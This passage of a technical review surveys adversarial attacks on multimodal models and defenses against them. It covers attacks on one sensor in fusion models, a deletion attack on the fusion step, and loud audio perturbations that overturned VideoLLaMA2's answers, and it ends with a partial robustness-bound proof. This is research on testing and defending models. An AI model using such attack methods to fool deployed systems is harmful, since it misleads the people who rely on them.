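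The attacker doesn't need to know what the other inputs contain. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on one modality, attacked that classifier, and gave the altered input to the fused model along with two clean inputs. The fused model's action accuracy was still only 0.1% to 0.4%. But the single-input classifier used the same pretrained encoders as the fused model, so the result shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the fusion step but doesn't show whether they need access to the encoders.

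Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in an earlier study with two inputs, *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*. They attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene from a color image and a thermal image, and scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over nine classes. A PGD attack of 10 intensity levels out of 255 reduced the score to 53% of its clean value when applied to the color image, 55% when applied to the thermal image, and 35% when applied to both.

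With one sensor clean, the model kept about half of its score, but that overstates how much performance the clean sensor saved. One of the nine classes is background, so a model that labeled every pixel background could score up to 0.11, about 29% of the clean score of 0.38. With a limit of 40 levels, the attack on the color image lowered the score to 0.108. The PGD attack was also weaker than it should have been, since at 10 levels the one-step FGSM attack on the color image did more damage. Yu and colleagues conclude that the fused model is as vulnerable as a single-sensor one, but they report no results for a single-sensor model.

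A fusion layer that made one detector more tolerant of random noise did not make another robust to these attacks. Kim and Ghosh also designed a layer that selectively mixes feature channels from different inputs, and by itself it raised AVOD's worst score under noise from 47.4 to 62.0. Yang and colleagues put that layer into their own car detector and trained it on adversarial examples. The detector's precision was between 4.0 and 9.4 under attack and dropped to 71.4 on clean inputs.

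### Finding the odd input out

If the inputs are redundant, an altered one should disagree with the rest. Yang and colleagues built a defense, odd-one-out fusion, on this idea. For a model with $k$ inputs it works as follows:

1. The existing encoders, trained on clean data and left unchanged, turn each input $x_i$ into features $z_i$.
2. A small detector network $o$ reads all the features together and gives $k+1$ probabilities: one for each input being the altered one, and one for no alteration.
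3. In parallel, $k+1$ small fusion networks combine the features. Network $e_i$ leaves out input $i$, and the last network, $e_{k+1}$, uses everything.
4. The model adds up their outputs, weighted by the detector's probabilities:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z)$$

If the detector gives a very high probability that the sound is altered, nearly all the weight goes to the network that never receives the sound. Training uses each example clean and then once with each input attacked, and the attacks target the whole defended model, including the detector. The loss penalizes wrong labels and wrong predictions about which input was altered. Training updates only the detector and the fusion networks, which made up about 3% of the parameters in the car-detection model.

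The table gives action accuracy for kitchen videos and average precision for cars. The fourth column shows results for the better of two earlier defenses, adapted to the same attacks. The last column shows how often the detector correctly identified the attacked input; guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Attacked input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out | Earlier defense | Model without that input | Input identified |
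|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: picture | 0.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 73.4% |
| Kitchen: motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 88.6% |
| Kitchen: sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 8.0 | 25.6 | 84.7% |
| Cars: photograph | 14.3 | 85.1 | 57.2 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| Cars: LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 46.5 | 93.2 | 98.2% |
| Cars: stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 41.6 | 92.8 | 98.0% |

On clean data, the defense slightly raised action accuracy, to 31.4%, and lowered car precision by 2.9 points. Under attack, the defended car detector stayed within 6 points of a model that never receives the attacked input. The defended kitchen model came closest to the equivalent model when the attack was on motion, which was also the attack the defense identified best, and was furthest from it when the attack was on the picture.

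Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The three driving inputs all show the same scene from the same viewpoint, so a car in both depth maps but not in the photograph's features is a clear mismatch. In a kitchen video, the motion of a hand and the sound in the room may have little in common, so a picture that doesn't fit is harder to detect. The detector also wrongly flagged a third of the unaltered kitchen clips, but only 4% of the unaltered driving scenes.

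This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The detector trains on features altered by PGD, so it may learn to recognize altered encoder outputs whether or not they disagree with the others. When it compared the predictions of single-input models instead of their full features, it identified attacks on the kitchen inputs only 41% to 55% of the time. This hints that disagreement between inputs isn't the only useful signal, because comparing predictions should otherwise have worked better. A test with clean inputs swapped between clips would help, because those inputs disagree without being perturbed.

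Accurate detection seems to matter for the kitchen and car tasks. With a random detector, kitchen accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0% and car precision to between 1.1 and 17.9. On the sentiment task, though, a random detector lowered performance by at most about 8 points.

The results also show why a defense should be tested with attacks made for it. When the picture was attacked with perturbations made for a single-input classifier, the three defended kitchen models scored similarly, between 21.1% and 24.5%. When the attacks were made for each defended model, the two earlier defenses fell to 6.6% and 6.2%, while odd-one-out fusion scored 16.8%.

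The method needs at least three inputs and an attacker who alters only one. With two inputs, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which input to drop.

### Evidence that fusion helps

Wang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about combining camera and LiDAR. They built all their main detectors on the same network, YOLOv4, and trained them from scratch on Waymo driving scenes. On clean scenes, early fusion scored a mean average precision of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. When they attacked one sensor, the fused detectors also did better than a detector that used only that sensor. The advantage was largest for attacks on LiDAR and for attacks on the full camera image, where early fusion did much better than the camera-only model.

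Early fusion was also much more robust than late fusion against full-image attacks. In the other three settings (image changes inside car boxes, LiDAR changes everywhere, and LiDAR changes inside car boxes), the two were almost equally robust. The evidence that early fusion is more robust therefore comes mostly from one kind of attack, and the advantage largely disappeared after adversarial training.

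The white-box LiDAR attack may have been far from the worst case, because perturbations made with the detectors' own gradients harmed them about as little as perturbations made for a different model. Using the target's own gradients should normally make an attack much stronger. The detectors receive LiDAR as a depth map, and converting points into that map partly smooths out small shifts. AVOD receives a bird's-eye view that preserves the shifts, and Wang and colleagues found it very vulnerable through LiDAR. On KITTI, their early-fusion detector was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks, apparently because it hardly used LiDAR.

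Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) found an even larger advantage for fusion in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*. They classified patients as normal or abnormal from two chest X-rays and a radiologist's written report. Their late-fusion model combines the outputs of separately trained image and text classifiers, using learned weights. A PGD attack on the X-rays with a limit of 0.03 lowered its F1-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) from 93.7 to 92.3. The image classifier alone scored 0.0 under the same attack.

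But the text includes the radiologist's findings and impression, which often come close to stating the answer, and the image classifier was poor even without an attack. The clean text protected the model because the model relied mostly on text. When Mozhegova and colleagues replaced words in the report with synonyms, the clean X-rays gave no protection. Late fusion scored 33.0, slightly below the 37.3 of the text classifier alone.

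The paper's simplest fusion method adds the outputs of an image classifier and a text classifier with fixed, equal weights. Under the same PGD attack on the X-rays, it scored 14.7, against 92.3 for late fusion. The two designs differ mainly in how much weight they give the image, which helps explain the gap.

### How little the existence theorem shows

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, use a theorem to argue against the idea that a clean modality acts as a backup when another is attacked. According to the theorem, there is at least one example on which an attack on one modality breaks the fused model, even though the attack is no larger than the one needed to break that modality's own classifier.

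The proof uses two classes, $-1$ and $+1$, and a fused score that is the sum of an audio score and a video score. The correct class is $-1$. The audio score is $-s$, which is right, and the video score is $+t$, which is wrong. If $s < t$, the fused model is already wrong without an attack. If $s \ge t$, it starts out right, and the attacker moves the audio score from $-s$ to $-t/2$. The audio classifier alone would still be right, but the fused score is now

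$$-\frac{t}{2} + t = \frac{t}{2} > 0$$

and the fused model is wrong. The attacker had to overcome only $s - t$ where the audio classifier had a lead of $s$.

The proof depends on choosing an example where the clean modality is already wrong. If the video is right, with a score of $-t$, the attacker has to overcome $s + t$, so fusion makes the example harder to attack. The theorem shows that fusion doesn't help on every example, but a second sensor can be worth having even so. It doesn't establish how common the harmful examples are. It also assumes that fusion leaves the two scores unchanged, while joint training can change both encoders.

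In the same paper's experiments, fusion did better than the theorem might suggest. Li and colleagues trained on AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second clips with 527 types of sound event. Under attack, an audio-only model's mean average precision fell from 0.383 to 0.183. The fused model's fell from 0.427 to 0.310 when they attacked only the audio and to 0.182 when they attacked both modalities, so its advantage depended on the video staying clean.

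On Kinetics-Sounds, only clean video protected the model when the other input was attacked. Accuracy was 86.5% on clean clips, 85.6% with the audio attacked and 6.6% with the video attacked. Audio alone was a poor predictor on this dataset and couldn't replace the video.

### Attacks aimed at the fusion step

*Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduces MUROAN, an attack that tries to break the link between modalities by deleting a few data points, such as image patches or words in a text. PGD on one input does not specifically target this link.

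The attack treats a model as two functions. The first turns all the inputs into a joint list of numbers, called the fusion embedding, and the second turns this embedding into an answer. The attack first finds the data points whose removal changes the embedding. It then tries removing combinations of these points, starting with the smallest combinations, until the answer changes. Its budget is the number of points removed, not the size of the change to each one.

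On Pythia, a model that answers questions about pictures, the attack succeeded on every example and removed 1.16% of the points on average. On two models that detect hateful memes, it succeeded 97.3% of the time on one, removing 16.9% of the points, and 83.3% of the time on the other, removing 5.7%. A well-known image attack that slightly changes nearly every pixel succeeded on 79.8% of the Pythia examples and on 59.1% and 47.2% of the memes for the two meme models.

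Vishwamitra and colleagues' comparison of attacks doesn't establish their conclusion that ordinary attacks overestimate the robustness of multimodal models. Deleting 1% of the points completely is not a smaller change than altering 94% of them imperceptibly, because the two attacks have different kinds of budget. In their pilot study on 100 examples, PGD also fooled Pythia almost every time.

It is also unclear whether the attack exposes a flaw in fusion. If the attack erases the object a question is about, the information needed for the answer is gone, and a person might fail too. In the paper's opening example, the model's supposedly wrong answer after the deletion is "Nothing." Cases where the attack had to delete points from both the image and the text are more relevant to whether a clean modality can act as a backup, because in those cases the clean modality did protect the model when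 the attack deleted points from only the other one. The paper shows such cases but doesn't count them.

Adversarial training gave no protection in a small trial. A model trained on 247 attacked memes classified nearly all of them correctly but still failed on new attacked memes.

### One sound perturbation against video models

Recent models that take in sound, video and text are much larger than these classifiers and trained on far more data. In 2026, Hussain and colleagues tested whether clean video and a clean question protect such models. On AVQA, the multiple-choice benchmark, their shared sound perturbation overturned 96.0% of the correct answers given by VideoLLaMA2, a 2024 model, and cut its accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Guessing among a handful of options would score higher, so the perturbation led the model to wrong answers or stopped it from giving usable ones, rather than just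 hiding information.

The 13.8% success rate on the music benchmark, Music-AVQA, came from a perturbation the attackers had optimized on AVQA, so it doesn't show that the clean video protects the model there. When they optimized one on Music-AVQA itself, using only the objective that disrupts the audio encoder, it succeeded 89.1% of the time there and 2.3% of the time on AVQA. The model is vulnerable on both benchmarks, but a perturbation optimized on one transfers poorly to the other.

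The attacks are also less subtle than the paper's abstract suggests. The perturbation that produced the 96% figure has about four times the energy of the original sound.

| What the attack tries to do | Success on AVQA | Perturbation energy relative to the sound |
|---|---|---|
| All six objectives combined | 96.0% | 4.2 times |
| Move the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 1.5 times |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.9 times |
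| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | 1.3 times |
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 14 times |

Loudness alone doesn't explain the results, because the loudest perturbation in the table is the least effective. But even the third perturbation has nearly as much energy as the soundtrack, and a listener would presumably notice it. These experiments show that loud, carefully shaped noise can defeat a model even when its visual input is clean, but they don't show that inaudible noise can.

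In a transformer, the weight of each input depends on the inputs themselves, so an attacker can alter the soundtrack to make the model attend more to the sound and less to the clean video. This isn't possible in a model that combines its inputs with fixed weights. The attack on attention did its damage mainly in the first ten of the model's 28 layers.

There is little evidence about attackers who lack access to the model. Perturbations made for VideoLLaMA2 overturned fewer than 5% of the answers of two 2025 Qwen models, but that test used the objective in the last row of the table, which succeeded only 10.3% of the time even on VideoLLaMA2. Hussain and colleagues found that the much stronger encoder attack moved the features of the Qwen encoders less than those of VideoLLaMA2's encoder. This suggests that the attack would be weaker against the Qwen models, but doesn't show how often it would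 succeed.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A study can compare an attacked fused model with its own clean score, with a model that has only the attacked input, or with a model that doesn't have that input. The table lists these scores out of 100, using accuracy for Tian and Xu, mean average precision for AudioSet, F1 for the X-rays and average precision for cars. A dash marks a missing figure.

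| Fused model and attacked input | Fused, clean | Fused, attacked | Attacked input alone, attacked | Model without the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu: sound | 72.4 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 66.1 |
| Tian and Xu: frame | 72.4 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 36.0 |
| Li and colleagues, AudioSet: sound | 42.7 | 31.0 | 18.3 | – |
| Mozhegova and colleagues, late fusion: X-rays | 93.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, cars: LiDAR depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | – | 93.2 |

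In every row with the figures needed for the comparison, the fused model does better under attack than a model that has only the attacked input. In every row with a figure in the last column, the fused model does much worse than a model without that input. Both results hold for Tian and Xu's classifier, where adding frames to a sound-only model makes it more robust to attacks on the sound, and adding sound to a frame-only model makes it less robust to them. Papers that call fusion robust usually make the first comparison, but the second is more relevant to someone deciding whether to add a sensor to a working system.

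The attack budget also matters. Wang and colleagues used 2 intensity levels for adversarial training on images, and all their detectors did very badly under full-image attacks at the largest budgets they tested. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed 16 levels out of 256. The two driving studies' results may differ partly because one measured models that were beginning to fail and the other measured models that had already failed.

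The number of possible answers affects how far a score can fall. An attack on the kitchen model succeeds if it produces any of tens of thousands of wrong verb-noun pairs, but a normal-or-abnormal diagnosis has only one wrong answer.

The findings on early and late fusion conflict less than they seem to, because the papers again use the two names for different designs. Wang and colleagues' "early" model stacks the camera image and the depth maps before any encoder, and their "late" model joins features from separate encoders. Mozhegova and colleagues call joining features from separate encoders "early" and use "late" for combining predictions.

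Redundant inputs increase the robustness a model can achieve, but a model trained in the usual way may fall far short of that limit. The driving inputs were the most redundant of those that Yang and colleagues tested, yet an attack on the LiDAR depth map alone lowered the standard detector's precision for cars by 92 points. Adding that map to the other two inputs had raised its clean precision for cars by 0.3 points.

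## Which modality an attacker exploits

An attacker who can alter only one input would naturally target the modality the model relies on most. According to Yang, Wei and colleagues, a model is especially easy to fool through a modality that it prefers and whose encoder is also unstable under small changes. Testing whether preference alone identifies the best target requires a way to measure preference without an attack.

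### Measuring preference without an attack

Accuracy from one modality alone measures how informative that modality is, but not how much a multimodal model relies on it. Removing the modality from a trained model's input comes closer to measuring reliance, but some of the lost accuracy may come from the incomplete input being unlike the training data. Training a new model without that modality shows how much of the loss comes from the missing information.

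*Plug, Play, and Fortify* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements on CASIA-SURF, a dataset of color, depth and infrared face images. The model that used all three inputs was 98.1% accurate.

| Modality | Accuracy from it alone | Points lost by removing it | Points lost by retraining without it | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 97.3% | 5.9 | 3.4 | 23.3 billion |
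| Infrared | 92.5% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 billion |
| Color | 91.1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 billion |

All the measures give the same order. Retraining recovers 2.4 of the 5.9 points lost by removing depth, so about two-fifths of the loss occurred because the model hadn't been trained to work without depth.

The last column is Lu and colleagues' own preference score. They cut each image into 8-by-8 patches, separate the slow variations in each patch from the fast ones, and add up the ratios of slow to fast. They reason that networks learn smooth patterns first and so come to prefer modalities rich in them. The score ranks the modalities correctly here but is a poor guide to how far apart they are, since depth scores about 130 times higher than color and is only 6 points more accurate. The score also depends only on the input, so two models trained differently on the same images would get the same score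 even if they preferred different modalities.

Hiding only part of an input, such as a tenth of a video, keeps the input closer to what the model saw in training than removing all of it does.

### Opposite answers on Kinetics-Sounds

Tian and Xu found that the frame was the better predictor and that attacking it did more damage. The table gives accuracy in percent. The momentum attack takes ten steps.

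| | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on sound alone | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| Network trained on the frame alone | 81.7 | 66.1 |
| Audio-visual network, clean | 88.5 | 72.4 |
| One-step attack on sound | 50.0 | 33.4 |
| One-step attack on the frame | 25.0 | 15.1 |
| Momentum attack on sound | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Momentum attack on the frame | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Accuracy under the one-step attack depends heavily on which input is attacked, but under the momentum attack the difference nearly disappears, because attacking either input alone is enough to defeat the model. On MIT-MUSIC, the last two rows differ by five videos out of 104. In separate tests on Kinetics-Sounds, with a limit of 0.06 on each input, the one-step attack left 36.4% accuracy when aimed at the sound and 26.4% when aimed at the frame. With the momentum attack, the gap was under 2 points. On AVE, a third dataset,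 with 28 types of event, the one-step attack at the same limit also lowered accuracy more when aimed at the frame, leaving 24.9%, compared with 40.6% when aimed at the sound.

Tian and Xu didn't remove inputs from the trained audio-visual model, so these results compare each modality's vulnerability with its quality, not with how much the model relied on it. The model probably relied more on the frame, since adding the frame to the sound doubled accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, while adding the sound to the frame raised it by only 6 points.

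Attacking the frame was more effective than attacking the sound, even though the frame encoder seems to have been more robust. At the 0.06 limit, a one-step attack cut the sound-only network's accuracy from 36.0% to 1.9% and the frame-only network's from 66.1% to 18.7%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sound encoder, because a less accurate classifier has smaller margins for an attack to overcome. Still, the results suggest that the joint model's reliance on the frame mattered more than the sound encoder's vulnerability.

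Yang, Wei and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset. Their ordinary model relied more on sound, and attacking the sound reduced its accuracy to 11.0%, while attacking the frames reduced it to 61.6%. Attacking the sound lowered accuracy more across a range of attack radii. On VGGSound, a transformer they trained from scratch kept 43.1% accuracy under an attack on the frames and 22.8% under an attack on the sound.

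In a third study of Kinetics-Sounds, the model again relied more on vision than on sound. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, hid up to 30% of each clip. Hiding part of the video lowered the model's performance more than hiding the same share of the sound, by a margin of 12.3%. Hiding the same moments in both inputs did more harm than hiding different moments, presumably because each modality can fill gaps in the other. Their attacks always changed both inputs, so the study doesn't show whether attacking vision alone would work better than attacking sound alone.

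### Encoders, frames and budgets

The three studies share a dataset but little else.

| | Tian and Xu | Yang, Wei and colleagues | Zhang, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 27 | 31 | 27 |
| Sound encoder | Small network on the raw waveform | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
| Image encoder | Pretrained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG |
| Images per clip | 1 | 3 | Several |
| Modality favored | Frame | Sound | Video |
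| Evidence for that | Separate networks | Removal | Masking |
| More damaging single attack | Frame | Sound | Not tested |

Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. Tian and Xu's image encoder was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, while their sound encoder was a small eight-layer network that took six seconds of waveform as input. Yang, Wei and colleagues used ResNet-18 for both modalities, and they mention pretraining for another dataset, UCF101, but not for Kinetics-Sounds. ResNet-18 expects a two-dimensional input, so the sound was presumably converted to a spectrogram, in which pitch and rhythm are much easier to detect than in a waveform.

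CRMT training raised accuracy without the sound from 23.0% to 59.1%, so the frames in their version did contain useful information. Ordinary training had left much of it unused.

The paper's tests with other encoders show the effect of the encoder more directly. With ResNet-18 for both inputs, removing the frames lowered the score by 16.3 points and removing the sound lowered it by 41.3. Replacing the sound encoder with a transformer changed the losses to 21.5 and 28.4, so the bias toward sound became much weaker. Using larger ResNets for both inputs left the bias almost unchanged. Because these comparisons come from one paper and one dataset, they are better evidence than a comparison between papers.

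The contributions of AlexNet and VGG in the third study are harder to determine because the paper is inconsistent about which network processed which modality. The table follows the paper's description of the masking test, with VGG for images and AlexNet for sound, but the paper's description of the main experiments reverses them.

The attack budgets differ even more than the encoders. Tian and Xu's limit of 0.06 applies to every pixel. On a 224-by-224-pixel frame, a one-step attack that uses the full limit has an L2 length of about 23. Yang, Wei and colleagues allowed an L2 length of 1.0, an average change of about 0.0015 per value over three such frames. If both groups store pixels on the same scale, the first attack changes a typical pixel about 40 times as much as the second.

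The second group's attack on the frames also seems weak compared with deleting them. The ordinary model lost 2.7 points under the frame attack, but 16.3 when the frames were deleted. It lost 53.3 points under the sound attack, more than the 41.3 it lost when the sound was deleted. So the frame attack left some useful information in the frames, while the sound attack made the sound misleading. A larger radius for the frame attack might have narrowed the gap between the two attacks or even reversed it.

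Fusion can change the better target even when the dataset, the encoders and the budget stay the same. Tian and Xu tried five ways of combining features on MIT-MUSIC, with one-step attacks:

| Fusion | Clean | Attack on sound | Attack on the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 88.5% | 51.9% | 45.2% |
| Gated concatenation | 89.4% | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| Sum | 88.5% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Gated sum | 89.4% | 33.7% | 44.2% |
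| FiLM | 83.7% | 28.9% | 39.4% |

The gated versions let each modality scale the other's features, and FiLM lets the sound scale the frame's features before adding the two. Attacking the frame lowers accuracy more under both kinds of concatenation, and attacking the sound lowers it more under the other three fusion methods. Accuracy under an attack on the frame hardly varies between methods, so nearly all of the change comes from accuracy under an attack on the sound.

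One possible reason is that a classifier on concatenated features has separate weights for sound and frame, so it can give the sound less influence. A classifier on summed features applies the same weights to both, so only the encoders can limit the sound's contribution. Gated concatenation also keeps separate weights, and it behaves much more like plain concatenation than like the gated sum. The two targets differ by 10 or 11 videos in each of the last three rows, so the comparison needs repeating on a larger test set. If the differences hold up, a modality's quality is a poor guide to the best target, because the frame is the better predictor whichever fusion method follows.

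### Changing the preference without moving the weak point

If a model's preference for one modality determined the best target, a model that came to rely less on sound should become harder to fool through sound. Yang, Wei and colleagues report enough results on Kinetics-Sounds to check this. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy fell from its own clean score. Gradient Blending is a training method that also trains each modality to predict the label by itself. Adversarial training here means training on multimodal attacks.

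| Training | Frames removed | Sound removed | Frames attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.3 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 53.3 |
| Gradient Blending | 22.1 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial training | 17.4 | 39.4 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 21.5 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 29.8 |

Gradient Blending made the model rely almost equally on the frames and the sound, but an attack on the sound did as much damage as before. After adversarial training, the model relied on sound almost as much as the ordinary model did, but the attack did about half the damage. The last model relied more on the frames than on the sound, but was still much easier to fool through the sound.

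The last column is stable partly because losses are measured in points. As a share of clean accuracy, the ordinary model lost 83% to the sound attack and the Gradient Blending model lost 78%, so evening out the preference may have helped a little. The weakness of the frame attack, explained above, also exaggerates the difference between the last two columns, but it can't explain the differences within the "Sound attacked" column, where the attack is the same in every row. In these models, whether training included attacks predicts vulnerability through sound much better than preference does.

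### Text, video and depth maps

Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a model with three inputs, which gives a full ranking of modalities to compare. The model classified short segments of movie-review videos from the CMU-MOSI dataset as positive or negative, and it got 79.8% of clean segments right.

| Modality | Points lost by training without it | Points lost by attacking it | Limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
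| Text | 10.0 | 40.3 | One word per sentence |
| Video | 6.5 | 28.6 | 8/256 |
| Audio | 1.2 | 22.9 | 0.8 |

The modalities rank in the same order by preference and by damage here, if retraining is an acceptable measure of preference. Attacking text also did the most damage on a harder version of the task with seven levels of sentiment, where attacks on video and audio did nearly equal damage (29.9 and 28.3 points).

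The agreement could be partly luck, because the three limits aren't comparable. An attacker can do damage through a modality that contributes little to accuracy. A model without audio is almost as accurate as one with it, but attacking the audio lowers accuracy by 23 points.

In the same group's driving experiment, the inputs that contributed more to clean performance were less damaging to attack. For cars, training without the photograph lowered average precision by 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 without the stereo depth map and 0.3 without the LiDAR depth map. But attacking the photograph did the least damage, and attacking the LiDAR map did the most. This reversal is only weak evidence, because the clean differences are small and all three attacks nearly destroyed the detector's performance. On kitchen videos, the inputs could not be ranked by attack damage because attacking any one of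 them reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

Whether an attacker can use gradients on an input also matters. Yang, Wei and colleagues' dish-naming model relied almost entirely on the text, and removing the photograph lowered its accuracy only from 82.2% to 78.3%. But an attacker limited to small numerical changes could target only the photograph, and the gradient attack on it lowered accuracy to 72.8%, which is less than the model achieved with no photograph.

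Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran their feature attacks, with equal relative limits, on CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of opinion videos with the same three modalities. Video was the most vulnerable. This differs from the result on CMU-MOSI, but the two experiments used different datasets and different kinds of attack.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure which modality their model preferred, so the CMU-MOSEI result doesn't clearly show that a model can prefer one modality and be vulnerable through another. Text is usually the best predictor of sentiment, but their model may have relied on video. Video also wasn't the only weakness. For three of the four training methods they tried, models trained only on attacks against video did worse under a joint attack than models trained on attacks against all modalities.

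*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on detecting hateful memes. Attacks on the image and on the text did almost equal damage. A PGD attack lowered the F1-score from 75.0 to 62.34 when applied to the image and to 62.29 when applied to the text. A one-step attack lowered it to 64.00 and 63.55 respectively. The abstract nonetheless describes vision as consistently the weaker modality. It reports that CLIP's features shift more when the image changes, but a larger shift doesn't necessarily change the answer.

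This test may have missed a real difference. Attacking both inputs with PGD lowered the score only to 61.12, barely below the score under either single attack. White-box attacks on undefended models usually do far more damage than that, so either these attacks were weak or the score could not fall much further. The study also did not separately measure which modality CLIP preferred.

### Attacks on the agreement between modalities

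An attacker who can change both inputs may do better by making them conflict. Zhang, Liang and colleagues built such an attack after comparing four standard attacks on audio-visual models. The attacks that transferred better to other models also left a lower cosine similarity between the sound and image features. Their misalignment attack is therefore designed to raise the classification loss and lower that similarity at the same time.

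The comparison doesn't show that disagreement caused the better transfer. An attack that moves the features further will often lower their similarity as a side effect, and four attacks are a small sample for a correlation. The misalignment attack's own results are better evidence. On MIT-MUSIC, its perturbations, made for one model, fooled eight models 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method. A second attack, which targets features that stay stable over time, reached 95.2%, and the two together reached 97.1%. So disrupting the agreement between modalities isn't the only way to get strong transfer.

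The combined attack also worked on a much larger model without using its gradients. Zhang and colleagues used a group of small classifiers to make 100 altered clips, then asked the 2024 model VideoLLaMA2 to name the main object making the sound in each. It got 74 wrong, compared with 41 when the clips were made with the best earlier method. The combined attack changed both sound and video, so the model had no unaltered video to fall back on.

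Low similarity isn't harmful in itself. Tian and Xu trained a model to keep its sound and image features dissimilar, and its accuracy on MIT-MUSIC under a one-step attack on the sound rose from 51.9% to 70.2%. The two findings are compatible because their classifier was trained on dissimilar features, while the misalignment attack moves features away from the arrangement the classifier learned.

### How far preference predicts the best target

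A modality must have some influence on the model's decision to be a good target. Beyond that, there is little evidence of a link between a model's preference for a modality and that modality's vulnerability. The clearest case of the two coinciding is Yang, Wei and colleagues' ordinarily trained model, on which they measured both, but their other training methods changed one without the other. Their qualified claim, which also requires the preferred modality's encoder to be unstable, fits these results better than a rule based on preference alone.

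*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in language models that take several kinds of input. Of these, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. These counts reflect where researchers have looked, so they don't show which modality is weakest, and the relative weakness of audio remains largely unknown.

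A better test would keep the encoders fixed, vary the model's preference between modalities through training, and attack each modality over a range of budgets, including some too small to defeat the model completely. It would also report the results of removing and of attacking each modality for the same trained models.

Knowing in advance which modality to attack matters less to an attacker with full access, who can try each one and keep the one that works. An attacker without that access has to guess, and the model's preferred modality is a reasonable first guess. A defender who protects only that modality, however, could leave another input exposed, such as the audio in CMU-MOSI.

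## How margin, fusion weight and sensitivity set the robust radius

Yang, Wei and colleagues derived their claim about preferred, unstable modalities from a lower bound on the robustness radius $P(x)$, the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the true class tie with a rival. The bound applies to classifiers like the one in the running example, in which each encoder receives only its own modality and a linear layer adds up the contributions.

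### Splitting the lead into parts

Take one clip that the model labels correctly, with true class $y$, and one rival class $j$. Let $f_1(x_1)$ and $f_2(x_2)$ be the features of the two modalities. Let $w_m$ be the classifier's weights for class $y$ on modality $m$ minus its weights for class $j$. The model's lead $G$, the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $j$, is

$$G = w_1\cdot f_1(x_1) + w_2\cdot f_2(x_2) + \beta$$

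where $\beta$ is the difference between the two classes' constants. Each product then splits into two factors:

$$c_m = \|w_m\|_2, \qquad z_m = \frac{w_m\cdot f_m(x_m)}{\|w_m\|_2}, \qquad G = c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + \beta$$

The margin $z_m$ is the distance from the clip's features to the boundary where modality $m$, on its own, would score both classes equally. It is negative if that modality scores the rival higher. The fusion weight $c_m$ is how much the lead changes when $z_m$ changes by 1.

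The third quantity is the sensitivity $t_m$, which describes how quickly a change to the raw input can change the margin. It is a Lipschitz constant, the smallest number that satisfies

$$|z_m(x_m) - z_m(x_m')| \le t_m\,\|x_m - x_m'\|_2$$

for every altered input $x_m'$. It works like a speed limit. If $t_m = 3$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the margin by at most 0.3, though most perturbations of that length will change it by less.

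Yang and colleagues call the product $\eta_m = c_m t_m$ the vulnerability indicator of modality $m$. It is the most the lead can fall per unit of perturbation in that modality. In the invented tap-dancing clip, the sound contributes 2.0 to the lead and the frame 0.5, so $G = 2.5$. The two indicators are the rates used earlier to compare budgets, 4 for the sound and 3 for the frame.

### The proof

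Suppose $y$ and $j$ tie on an altered clip. Let $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ be the clip's margins, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the perturbations that produced it.

1. Because the two classes tie, $c_1z_1' + c_2z_2' + \beta = 0$.
2. Subtracting this from the formula for the lead removes $\beta$ and leaves $G = c_1(z_1 - z_1') + c_2(z_2 - z_2')$.
3. A number never exceeds its absolute value, so $G \le c_1|z_1 - z_1'| + c_2|z_2 - z_2'|$.
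4. The definition of sensitivity turns changes in margin into sizes of perturbation: $G \le \eta_1\|\delta_1\|_2 + \eta_2\|\delta_2\|_2$.
5. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 \le \sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}$. With the indicators as $a$ and the perturbation lengths as $b$, it gives $G \le \sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}\;\|\delta\|_2$, where $\delta$ is the whole perturbation.

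Dividing by the square root gives the bound for a joint attack with one shared radius:

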